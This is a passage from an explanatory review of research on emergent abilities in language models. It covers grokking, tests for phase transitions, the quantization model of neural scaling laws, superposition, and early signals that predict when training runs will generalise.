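Schaeffer described the result more strongly in public than in the paper. He told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says it does not rule out real emergent abilities in large language models. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

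There is also a limit to how fast a jump the scoring can create. For a ten-token score to rise from 10% to 90%, the loss per token has to fall from 0.23 to about 0.01, a factor of 22. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in model size divides the size penalty by only about 2.2, so at that rate the rise would take nearly four tenfold increases. If an ability goes from almost absent to almost perfect within a single tenfold increase, the loss on that task must be falling much faster than the average loss over all text, and the choice of score doesn't explain why.

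The strict score is still valid when a smoother one is available. A program with one incorrect token may not run, and a user who needs an exact sum gains little from a nearly correct one. The strict score may be the one that matters for predicting when a model will become useful or dangerous, while the smoother score shows how close the model is to that point.

### Thresholds that survive a smoother score

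In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. Copies with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of model size.

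On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, each in English and Chinese. Models did no better than guessing on these until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

With a threshold like this, an ability can appear suddenly as models grow, even though the loss falls smoothly. Suppose, for illustration, that the same threshold held for models that follow the corrected Chinchilla formula and train on 1.4 trillion tokens. A model would cross it at about 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers who tested models with 700 million and 7 billion parameters would see chance performance in the smaller model and a new ability in the larger one, although the loss fell only from 2.30 to 2.07.

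Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exam questions to check whether the threshold came from all-or-nothing marking. The probability that models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before then, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. With four options, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. The second model is less overconfident, but neither model's answers depend on the question. In the experiment, the Brier score fell below 0.75 only after the threshold.

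They make the same objection to the LaMDA results that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown, so the smooth curve for the smaller models mostly reflected changes in how those models guessed. The calculation depends on an assumption about how the published scores were scaled.

This is a strong reply on multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't support the original claim of sudden jumps, because scores climbed gradually after the threshold. The smoother scores also covered only the exam questions, since Du and colleagues marked the word problems by exact match. The value of 2.2 is specific to their text and their way of splitting it into tokens, and they warn against comparing losses between models trained on different text.

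Their results also fit poorly with the capacity explanation. In the mixture experiment, a network had to be large before it could learn addition. In Du and colleagues' experiment, a smaller model trained for longer reached the same loss as a larger one and did equally well. That is hard to reconcile with a minimum size for these abilities, at least between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Du and colleagues suggest a connection with grokking, though they didn't test it. A model could fit some patterns completely, such as addition, while it was still far from fitting its training text as a whole.

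### Two steps of one task, learned at different times

A toy model can avoid the scoring problem if its answers are continuous quantities. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) designed one in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*. Each example contains several points moving in five dimensions. Each point follows its own fixed rule, a random rotation or reflection that the network must infer from the positions it is given. The example shows a few positions of one point, switches to another, and later returns to the first. A label at the start of each stretch identifies the point that follows. The labels change between examples, so the network can't memorise them.

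When the example returns to an earlier point, the network should predict where that point goes next. The score is the squared distance between the prediction and the true position, so any small improvement in the prediction slightly improves the score.

The main network, a transformer with 2.4 million parameters, learned to predict the second position after a return much earlier in training than the first. Both predictions require it to recall the point's rule. For the first position, it can identify the point only from the label. For the second, it can also use the first position to infer which earlier point could have led there. The network learned to use the label later, even though that method seems easier to a person. Daniels and colleagues pruned away the connections that each prediction didn't need and found that the two relied on completely distinct circuits.

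They also found this gap in saved copies of OLMo, a public language model, which learned to continue a translation before it learned to start one. A score that required the whole translation to be right would have hidden the earlier ability, because it would have stayed low until the model learned to start.

This result partly supports both explanations. A strict score can hide partial ability, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue. But the ability to use the label appeared late even on a continuous score, so the scoring didn't cause that delay. *Emergence, pretraining loss and associative recall* (2025) used the same family of problems to explore the idea that abilities emerge largely as a function of pretraining loss, which would match the thresholds that Du and colleagues found. These jumps occur during training, though, and the findings apply to model size only if larger models reach the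 same loss in the same way.

### One run per size

Graphs of emergent abilities usually show one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks at each size, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

Researchers trained 200 transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success when the successful group became the larger one.

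Suppose, as an invented example, that a successful training run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and that the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95%. The average score rises steadily, but with only one run at each size, the score can jump from 5% to 90%.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 13.5% |
| Second | 40% | 39% |
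| Third | 70% | 64.5% |
| Largest | 95% | 86% |

Suppose a researcher trains one network at each size. About three times in four, the score will jump once, from 5% to 90%, at a size that depends on luck. In most of the remaining cases, the score will rise and then fall back at some larger size.

Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by its highest loss on any single token, a measure that changes smoothly, and the networks still fell into two groups. Strict marking therefore did not create the groups, and a continuous score does not always turn a jump into a gradual rise.

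The odds of success changed abruptly at one point. Single-layer networks never learned the longer sums, however wide they were. Some runs began to succeed once networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer in the series that varied width. Zhao and colleagues take these as the minimum capacity for the skill. It took larger networks for most runs to succeed, so a graph with one run per size would usually overestimate the minimum.

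Retraining a large language model 80 times is too expensive, so researchers approximated it by taking the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, replacing its last attention layer and output layer with random weights 80 times, and training each version on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored close to zero. With 10% questions, some versions still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. With more than 20% questions, every version scored roughly 25% or more. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, there was no group of versions scoring near zero with 10% questions.

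The loss on the exam questions also split into groups at 10%, while the pretraining loss did not. So a predictable average loss doesn't guarantee a predictable result on a particular skill. The ability was modest, though. A score near zero means that the model didn't answer with one of the four letters, so the groups differed mainly in whether a model had relearned the format. Learning the format could also explain part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on exam questions. And replacing the last layers of a finished model is a much smaller change than training a model from scratch.

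A third experiment is closer to grokking because it involved competing rules. Small transformers learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, based on grammar, and a wrong one, based on word order. With three layers, most networks applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the two. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The extra layers made networks more consistent, but which rule a network followed still depended on chance.

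These results also make the averages in the experiments by Huang and colleagues ambiguous. An average accuracy of 50% over 11 runs could mean that every network had learned half the sums, or that about half the networks had learned all of them. Individual runs did show partial generalisation, so the regime exists, but we can't tell from the averages how common it is.

### What would count as a true transition

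A change is a phase transition only if it gets sharper as the system grows, so physicists compare systems of different sizes. If the change stays rounded in larger systems, it is a smooth change called a crossover, even if it is steep.

The jump produced by strict marking fails this test. If the length of the answer is treated as the size of the system, the curve would have to get sharper for longer answers to pass. Raising the score from 10% to 90% requires the loss per token to fall by a factor of 22, whether the answer has ten tokens or a thousand. If the loss falls as a power law, a longer answer therefore moves the rise to larger models without making it steeper on the usual logarithmic axis.

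Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the test to modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They treated the modulus P as the size of the system and kept the architecture fixed as a two-layer transformer of width 128. They rejected width, depth and parameter count as measures of size because varying them changes the kind of model. For 13 primes from 53 to 251, they varied the fraction of the addition table used for training and trained 50 networks for each combination of prime and fraction. They studied the region near the apparent boundary more closely with six primes up to 397.

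They needed a measure of order inside the network that didn't rely on accuracy. They recorded its activity on held-out sums, found the five directions in which that activity varied most, and calculated

m = ln(share of variation in those five directions / share in all the others)

The value of m is about 1.4 if the five directions hold 80% of the variation and about 4.6 if they hold 99%. A high value means the activity has become concentrated in a few patterns, as expected when a network represents numbers on a few circles.

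The first check was whether m rose more sharply with the training fraction when P was larger, and it did. For the second, they calculated

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets mean an average over the 50 networks. U describes how the results are spread. At a true transition the spread should have the same shape for every system size, so the curves of U for different P should cross at the same training fraction. They crossed near 0.39 in the broad study and near 0.42 in the closer one.

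The third check used the differences between the 50 networks, which peak near the boundary. This peak keeps growing with P in a transition but levels off in a crossover. Bi and colleagues fitted a growing curve and a levelling curve, then compared them using the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit and adjusts for the number of parameters. Both curves had two parameters, so the comparison depended only on fit. The growing curve scored better by 11.4 points in the broad study and 16.8 in the closer one. If each prime counts as one data point, the levelling curve's squared error was about 2.4 times the growing curve's in the broad study and 16 times in the closer one.

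The type of transition is unresolved. In a first-order transition, such as freezing, two states coexist at the boundary. In a continuous one, such as a magnet losing its magnetism when heated, the order fades without a jump. For the largest primes, U fell below zero, a possible sign of a first-order transition. But the 50 networks near the boundary did not form two groups, as they should if two states coexisted.

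Bi and colleagues listed four results that would have counted against their claim: no sharpening, crossings that drifted as P grew, a peak that levelled off, and a shared crossing that disappeared under closer study. They found none of these, which makes their claim much stronger than one based on the shape of a single curve.

The experiment still has limits. The largest prime is less than eight times the smallest, and the researchers tested only one form of crossover and kept only the main cluster of crossings. Training stopped after at most 40,000 steps, and networks take much longer to generalise when data is scarce, so some networks on the wrong side of the boundary may have needed more time. The shared boundary also fits poorly with the results of Nanda and colleagues, who found that 30% of the table was enough at P = 401 but not at P = 53 with the same weight decay. This suggests that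 the required fraction falls as P grows. The networks and training settings were different, so the two findings don't strictly conflict, but the position of the boundary may depend on the set-up.

Even if the transition were confirmed, it would only describe how much data one small network needs to learn addition. It would not show that abilities undergo a phase transition as language models grow. Graphs of emergent abilities plot model size on the horizontal axis, where Bi and colleagues plot the training fraction, so model size cannot also serve as P. Researchers would need another quantity for that role and would have to show that the rise gets sharper as that quantity increases.

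### Looser uses of the physics vocabulary

Other papers from 2026 use the same terms with less evidence. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) trained small networks on XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Wang spread large gradients from one weight to others through an artificial network of links and measured how far each disturbance travelled. The largest disturbance grew as N^D, where N is the number of parameters. D was about 0.9 before the networks learned the function and 1.2 afterwards, so a tenfold increase in parameters made the largest disturbance about 8 times as large before learning and about 16 times as large after it.

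The comparison uses networks of eight sizes, more than most such claims are based on. But XOR has only four possible inputs, and the networks trained on all of them, so there were no held-out examples that could show a delay between memorising and generalising. Wang acknowledges this, calls the change an abrupt learning transition, and refers to a companion study for the same pattern in modular addition. A change in the exponent during training is also different from a change that becomes sharper as the system grows.

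Truong (2026) goes much further in *Emergence via Phase Transitions*, which proposes a single framework for grokking, the evolution of yeast and several problems in physics. The grokking evidence comes from 111 runs with seven primes from 23 to 97. A hyperbolic tangent, which is an S-shaped curve, accounted for 93% of the variation in the accuracy curves (R² = 0.93). Truong concludes that grokking belongs to a particular universality class, a family of physical systems that behave alike near a transition.

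A good fit to an S-shaped curve can't establish that a phase transition occurred. Davies and colleagues' account of pattern learning involves no phase transition, yet its S-shaped curve is also a hyperbolic tangent, after shifting and rescaling. Most quantities that start low, rise and level off would fit reasonably well. Bi and colleagues criticise the practice of fitting such a curve to a training run and declaring a transition.

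### Which jumps each explanation covers

The scoring method explains sudden jumps best on tasks with long answers and strict marking, such as multi-digit arithmetic. When researchers rescored the same outputs on a continuous scale, the jump disappeared. Scoring explains jumps less well on multiple-choice exams, where models can stay at chance even on a continuous score. A threshold in pretraining loss describes those results better, and some of the jump may reflect the model learning the test's format.

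Chance affects how nearly every published graph should be read. It matters most when a network can settle on one of several solutions, as with the grammar rules, and when a model is near the smallest size that can learn the skill. In these cases, a graph with only one run at each size can show a sharp step even if the probability of a given outcome changes gradually.

For now, competition between memorising and generalising explains the narrowest range of sudden jumps. It explains double descent in modular addition well, and when another task interferes, it can mean that addition appears only in much larger networks. In language models, the most likely candidates are skills that appear in a small number of often repeated examples. To test this, researchers could give models of several sizes a fixed set of such examples, vary the unrelated text around them, and compare models at the same pretraining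 loss over many seeds. If the unrelated text still delayed the skill in the smaller models, neither strict marking nor a general threshold in loss could fully explain the delay.

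## Whether many sudden steps add up to a smooth scaling law

If a language model learns very many skills, each suddenly but at a different time, its average loss can still fall smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a theory of scaling laws. It drew on research into small networks, including the conjecture by Nanda and colleagues that sudden changes may be common throughout training. If the theory is right, a smooth scaling curve is the sum of many jumps like those in toy models.

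### From skill frequencies to a power law

The theory assumes that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a method for adding numbers, and that at any moment the network either has a piece or lacks it. Michaud and colleagues call these pieces quanta. They assume that networks learn the most frequently used pieces first, and that frequency of use follows a power law. The share of examples that need the k-th most common piece is then proportional to

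k^−(a+1)

where a is a positive constant.

Suppose also that each example needs only one piece, and that learning any piece lowers the loss on its examples by the same amount. Once a network has learned the first n pieces, its excess loss, meaning the loss it could still remove by learning more, is proportional to the share of examples whose piece it lacks. Adding up those shares gives approximately

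∫ k^−(a+1) dk, from n to infinity, = n^−a / a

so the excess loss falls as n^−a. With a = 0.4, ten times as many pieces cut it about 2.5 times.

| Pieces learned | Share of examples that need a missing piece |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 5% |

In this example, only about 0.05% of examples need the hundredth piece, so the network can learn it suddenly without visibly changing the average loss. The result also holds under some changes to the assumptions. If the loss before the network learns a piece is higher for rare pieces than for common ones, the formula gains a slowly varying logarithmic term but still approaches a power law.

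Michaud and colleagues assume that every piece takes up the same number of parameters, so a network with ten times the parameters holds ten times the pieces. The exponent for model size is then *a*.

Data works differently. They assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples of a piece before it can learn it, and cite the data threshold in grokking as a precedent. A training set of D examples contains about D × k^−(a+1) examples of piece k, up to a constant. The last piece to reach the minimum is therefore the one for which

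n is proportional to D^(1/(a+1))

and the excess loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). With a = 0.4, ten times as much data lets the network learn only about five times as many pieces, which cuts the excess loss 1.9 times. Training steps on fresh data give the same exponent if the time to learn a piece is inversely proportional to how often it occurs.

The theory thus links two scaling exponents that researchers measure separately. If the exponent for parameters is a, the exponent for data should be a/(a+1), which is always smaller.

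### Five hundred parity puzzles

Michaud and colleagues first tested this on data they built to satisfy the assumptions. They combined 500 sparse parity puzzles, the task in which Barak and colleagues found hidden progress. Each example had 500 control bits, with only one switched on to show which puzzle applied, followed by 100 random bits. The answer was the parity of three of the random bits, with a different three for each puzzle. The puzzles' frequencies followed the power law with a = 0.4, so the most common puzzle appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

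The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each of the hundreds of puzzles stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, earlier for common puzzles than for rare ones. But the average loss over all puzzles fell smoothly and followed a scaling law. Larger networks and networks trained on more data solved more puzzles, roughly in order from most to least common.

The exponents matched less well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. Michaud and colleagues note that rare puzzles took less extra time than expected, since learning time grew as frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1. Correcting for this raises the prediction only to about 0.35. The length of the list probably matters too, because the derivation assumes an endless supply of pieces. With just 500, going from 10 solved puzzles to 100 should cut the loss by a factor of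 about four, compared with 2.5 for an endless list. A fitted exponent can therefore differ a good deal from *a* even if the proposed mechanism is exactly right.

### A version that can be solved exactly

The quantization model assumes that learning is abrupt without deriving this from how networks train. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, supplied a derivation for a simplified network. They gave it the answer to every parity puzzle in advance, so it only had to learn how strongly to use each one. That strength is the product of two weights. Each weight grows faster as the other gets larger, much as the three weights do in Barak and colleagues' idealised network. If full strength is 1 and the starting strength is r, the strength of skill k after time T is

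1 / (1 + (1/r − 1) e^(−2ηp_kT))

where η is the learning rate and p_k is the skill's frequency. This is an S-shaped curve that reaches its halfway point at

T = ln(1/r − 1) / (2ηp_k)

so a skill that occurs half as often takes twice as long. Adding up the curves reproduces the exponents a for parameters and a/(a+1) for data and training time. Nam and colleagues also derived one for computation, which they count as parameters multiplied by training time. The best use of a fixed budget is to train just long enough to learn every skill that fits. Learning N skills takes time proportional to N^(a+1), so the budget grows as N^(a+2) and the excess loss falls with exponent a/(a+2).

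A real network has to discover the relevant bits, which slows it down. Nam and colleagues represented this delay with one constant, which they set by training an ordinary two-layer network on a single puzzle. With that constant, the formula predicted when a network trained on five puzzles would learn each of them, even though the rarest was about 13 times less common than the first. *Position* suggests that such a crude model works because skills with very different frequencies develop at different times, so the network learns each almost separately. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, for two-layer networks that do have to find their features. Their network learns to imitate a target made of many neurons. It learns each target neuron abruptly, but the total error follows a smooth power law.

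### Skills learned one after another

Both theories let skills develop in parallel. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a network learned two parity puzzles, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare one should have taken ten times as long to learn but took only about twice as long, and the network began to improve quickly at it just as it finished learning the common one. The researchers call this the domino effect.

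The optimiser may explain why a network learns a rare skill only after it has almost learned a common one. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the gradient, so the rare skill always contributes a small push. Some optimisers use only the gradient's sign and take steps of a fixed size. Suppose the common skill pulls a weight up with strength 0.9 and the rare one pulls it down with strength 0.1. The sum is positive, so the weight goes up and the rare skill has no effect on the step. When the network has almost learned the common skill and its pull has shrunk to 0.01, the sum turns negative and the weight moves down by a full step, as the rare skill requires. Adam, which most of these experiments use, falls between the two methods.

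In the extreme case, every skill takes the same time to learn once its turn comes. With a = 0.4, the hundredth skill then arrives 100 times as late as the first, compared with 631 times as late in the quantization model. The exponent for training steps becomes a, the same as for parameters. When the team trained networks on 500 parity puzzles with various Adam settings, the best settings gave exponents between the two predictions. Scaling exponents therefore depend on both the optimiser and the data. The optimiser also affects grokking. In the same work, the sign-based optimiser almost eliminated the delay on addition modulo 59.

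Skills can also depend on each other. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization hypothesis for typically treating skills as independent. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) give each skill a priority equal to its frequency divided by its difficulty, instead of using frequency alone. A skill's difficulty depends on what the network already knows. Computing x⁸, for example, is hard from scratch but easy for a network that can already square a number.

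They tested this on parity puzzles that build on one another. In one experiment, each of 32 tasks took the NAND of its own parity and a parity shared by all the tasks. NAND outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. If a network has learned only the task's own parity, it can determine the answer when that parity is 0 but can do no better than chance when it is 1, so its average loss should be half a bit. One task's loss did plateau near half a bit, then fell sharply when the network learned the shared parity.

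The order in which the network learned tasks also depended on how often each task appeared in the data, so a list of skills isn't enough to determine the order. The network learned simpler tasks first when the composed tasks built from them were only slightly more frequent, but when the composed tasks were five times as frequent, it mostly learned those first, apparently without building on the simpler ones.

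A hierarchy could also explain the power law of use. Suppose each level has ten times as many skills as the one below, and each of those skills is needed 25 times less often. The skills, ranked by frequency, then roughly follow the power law with a = 0.4. However, Minniti and colleagues assume that these two rates stay in a fixed proportion, and have not measured whether they do in natural language.

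### What the Pythia models show

Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss of seven Pythia language models, ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (excluding embeddings), on about 10 million tokens of text. Across the six smallest models, the average loss followed a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model did not fit this trend, and they left it out when measuring the exponent.

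In the parity experiment, the losses form two groups because a network has either solved a puzzle or not, but the Pythia losses did not split this way. Values near zero were the most common, and their share grew with model size, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model gave a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but more often it improved at several sizes.

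The hypothesis can account for gradual curves if predicting most tokens takes many pieces, each of which helps a little. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes. But this makes the hypothesis much harder to refute, because any gradual curve could be the sum of enough small steps. They acknowledge that it may be simpler to treat the process as smooth. They also trained only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance.

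They looked for the pieces directly by grouping tokens for which the smallest model's loss had similar gradients, reasoning that such tokens use the same part of the network. Some of the 400 groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. If the theory holds, group size should fall as rank to the power −1.08. They measured a slope of −1.24, which they consider within their error of at least 0.2. That margin is too wide for a useful test, because a slope of −1.24 means a = 0.24, three times the value from the loss curve. On the parity data, where the correct slope was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1.

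### The predicted link between exponents

The link between the exponents a and a/(a+1) is a stricter test because it has no adjustable parameters. The paper's appendix compares it with published exponents, including those Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models at OpenAI in 2020 and those Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for Chinchilla.

| Measurements | Parameter exponent | Predicted exponent for data or steps | Measured exponent for data or steps |
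|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| The same data, refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, over training steps | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 |

The original Chinchilla values were a little closer to the prediction than to equal exponents. Michaud and colleagues found this interesting but called the evidence as a whole too messy to support or contradict their model. The correction published a year later removes that support, since the data exponent is now slightly larger than the parameter exponent. Kaplan and colleagues' fit also has a larger data exponent, while the Pythia values miss the prediction in the opposite direction. Part of the scatter comes from how the exponents were fitted. Kaplan and colleagues' formula, for instance, has no constant for the unpredictable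 part of text, which makes its exponents much smaller.

*Physics of Skill Learning* points out that the corrected Chinchilla values are nearly equal, as the domino model predicts. But that model requires each skill to be far more common than the next. With a = 0.35, the hundredth skill is only about 1.4% more common than the hundred-and-first. There is therefore little reason to expect skills to be learned strictly one after another, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

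### Newer tests on language models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, made the most extensive search for steps in real language models. They did more than 110 training runs, using models with up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of training data. For each token in a fixed set of test passages, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss over training to measure when the main drop happened, how large it was and how steep it was.

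The loss on different tokens dropped at very different times, but when the researchers aligned the curves by their midpoints, the average shapes were much alike. Many drops came early and progressively fewer came later, approximately following a power law. Combining this distribution of times with one typical drop reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve against training steps, amount of data and model size. Each token's loss tended to drop at about the same time across runs with different random seeds.

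This is good evidence that the shape of the overall curve depends mainly on when tokens improve, and it counts against the idea that every token's loss follows its own power law. It is weaker evidence that models learn in discrete pieces, because an S-shaped curve can fit a gradual decline as well as a sudden one. Fitting only the main drop also leaves out the smaller improvements that Michaud and colleagues saw at other scales. In addition, the distribution of times and the typical drop come from the same losses they are used to reconstruct.

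As an intervention, the team gave more weight to training text containing tokens whose predictions were due to improve in a chosen period, and the validation loss fell 11% faster. The measured times are evidently useful, but a network that learned gradually might also benefit from training on material when it is ready to learn it.

Sudden steps may also occur where a token's loss looks smooth. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits the change in each token's loss into contributions from different directions in the space of weights. Grouping tokens by these contributions revealed sudden improvements at points where the ordinary loss curve was smooth, as must happen if those tokens are polygenic. Grouping by the loss alone found only one fairly simple skill, continuing nouns that span several tokens.

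Models trained repeatedly on scarce data provide another test. In the Chinchilla formula, the penalty for having less data is the same at every model size. If knowledge comes in pieces, extra data should help a large model more, because a small one has no room for the extra pieces. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, and found that the penalty grew with model size. Their formula, SoftQ, treats model size and data as a joint bottleneck. It predicted held-out results better than the Chinchilla formula, which has the same number of adjustable constants, and better than an earlier formula based on quanta. The idea that knowledge comes in pieces led to a useful formula here, but any theory in which model size and data limit each other would predict a similar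 pattern.

### Scaling laws without discrete pieces

Ziming Liu, a co-author of the quantization model, also helped develop a rival to it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the fact that a language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. The model does this through superposition, which means that the representations overlap.

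In one experiment, researchers trained a toy network to compress and recover lists of features that occurred with different frequencies. With strong weight decay, the network represented each of the most common features in its own dimension and ignored the rest. The loss then came from the ignored features, as in the quantization model, and followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

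When weight decay was replaced by a pressure that kept every representation at about the same length, the network represented all the features at once, and the loss came from interference between them. When many directions share a space of m dimensions, the square of the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. Unless the feature frequencies were very uneven, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, whether they followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line.

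In four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap in the output layer also shrank roughly in inverse proportion to model width. The part of the loss that depended on size fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the −0.88 implied by Chinchilla's parameter exponent of 0.35. The Chinchilla curve is therefore compatible both with larger models learning more things and with larger models representing the same things with less overlap.

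The superposition explanation also has gaps. The analysis treats tokens as the features and doesn't model the layers that process them. The wider models in these families are also deeper, so a fit against width could partly reflect depth. The theory doesn't cover scaling with data or training time.

An older family of explanations relies on smooth geometry. Suppose the inputs lie on a surface with d dimensions, and a network approximates the right answer by dividing that surface into patches. Halving the width of the patches requires 4 times as many patches if d is 2, and 1,024 times as many if d is 10. The error falls as a power of the number of patches, with a smaller exponent in higher dimensions, and no skill appears suddenly. Ari Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses percolation theory, the study of how random links join things into clusters, to combine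 this explanation with quanta. In his model, a dataset forms either one dominant surface or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, so which explanation is right depends on the data.

Other theories start from the statistics of text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. From these two measurements, with no adjustable constants, they successfully predicted the data exponents of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia text. This is harder than choosing *a* to match a curve, though it covers only scaling with data.

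It is also uncertain whether scaling laws require a power law in the data. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a scaling law from the power law of word frequencies through a chain of theorems, though it does not predict the exact exponents. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found scaling laws in simplified data whose correlations had no power-law structure.

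### Why a matching curve does not identify the mechanism

A short calculation shows how little the average reveals. Keep the power law of frequencies, but let the loss on each skill fade in any way that depends only on how many examples of it the network has seen, which is proportional to T × p_k after T steps. Call the remaining fraction f(T × p_k). The total excess loss is then the sum over all skills of

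p_k × f(T × p_k)

Replacing k with u × T^(1/(a+1)) removes T from the function f and leaves a constant multiplied by T^(−a/(a+1)). Only the constant depends on f, provided that each skill's own loss falls faster than the total loss. If f is a sudden step from 1 to 0, the result is the quantization model, but a gradual exponential decay gives the same exponent. A smooth power law is therefore compatible with sudden learning but isn't evidence for it.

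Researchers could test the theories against each other by inserting an artificial skill into the training text at several frequencies and training models of many sizes, with several seeds for each. If the quantization model is right and a = 0.35, making the skill ten times rarer should make the model size needed to learn it about 5.5 times larger, and each model should either have the skill or lack it. If superposition sets the limit, even small models should have some trace of the skill, and the trace should get clearer as models get wider. Varying width and depth separately would also help, because the 1/m law applies only to width.

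## Whether small experiments can forecast large models

Developers can use small experiments to make forecasts without knowing why scaling laws hold. They may want to predict when a model will suddenly gain an ability during training, what loss a larger model will reach, or which abilities the larger model will have. These forecasts need different experiments, and so far loss has been much easier to forecast than abilities.

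### When a run will jump

The progress measures of Nanda and colleagues don't predict when a network will generalise, because nobody knows how much the measures must change before it does. Other researchers have looked for warning signs that don't require understanding the circuit.

Early oscillations in the training loss may predict whether a network will later generalise. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on modular arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. One network fitted its training data within 300 steps but took about 7,000 to generalise. For each combination, the team measured how strongly the training loss oscillated over the first 400 steps, after filtering out its slower trend. A map of oscillation strength across these settings looked much like a map of held-out accuracy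 at step 10,000. If the resemblance is reliable, researchers could stop unpromising runs after 400 steps.

However, the team compared the two maps by eye, using runs that had already finished. High learning rates also made the loss oscillate more without making the network generalise. The signal indicates only whether a network will generalise, not when.

*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) uses D, the exponent from the XOR experiments that links the largest disturbance in the gradients to network size. For transformers learning addition modulo 59, D was about 1.12 before they generalised and 0.92 afterwards. For networks that never generalised, it stayed above 1. Wang reports that the two groups separated 100 to 200 epochs before test accuracy changed. At epoch 100, D was about 1.02 in one group and 1.75 in the other.

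Nobody could have used D this way on a run in progress. D is the slope of a line fitted across networks of several widths, so a single run has no value of D. Wang also sorted the networks into groups after seeing which ones generalised. The groups covered different ranges of widths, which could account for part of the gap between them. Networks generalised anywhere from epoch 29 to epoch 3,000, depending on their size, so some may have done so before epoch 100.

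### A signal from the order of updates

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures how much the order of training updates affects a network's weights, which researchers can compute for a single network. They update one copy of the network on a batch of training examples, A, and then on a second batch, B. They update another copy on B and then A. If the loss has no curvature, both copies end up with the same weights. The signal is the distance between the two sets of weights, divided by the sizes of the two updates.

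Xu tested the signal on two tasks besides modular arithmetic. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the other task, it reads a string of brackets and reports how deeply they are nested at each point. The signal rose before generalisation in all 15 bracket runs that grokked and in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs. Changes to training that strengthened the signal made networks grok about 32% sooner on SCAN and 50% sooner on brackets, so the signal may help cause grokking. Strengthening it had no effect in modular arithmetic.

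Xu then fitted a formula to the SCAN runs for the warning time, meaning the number of steps between the signal and generalisation:

warning time = 0.149 × (step of generalisation)^1.18

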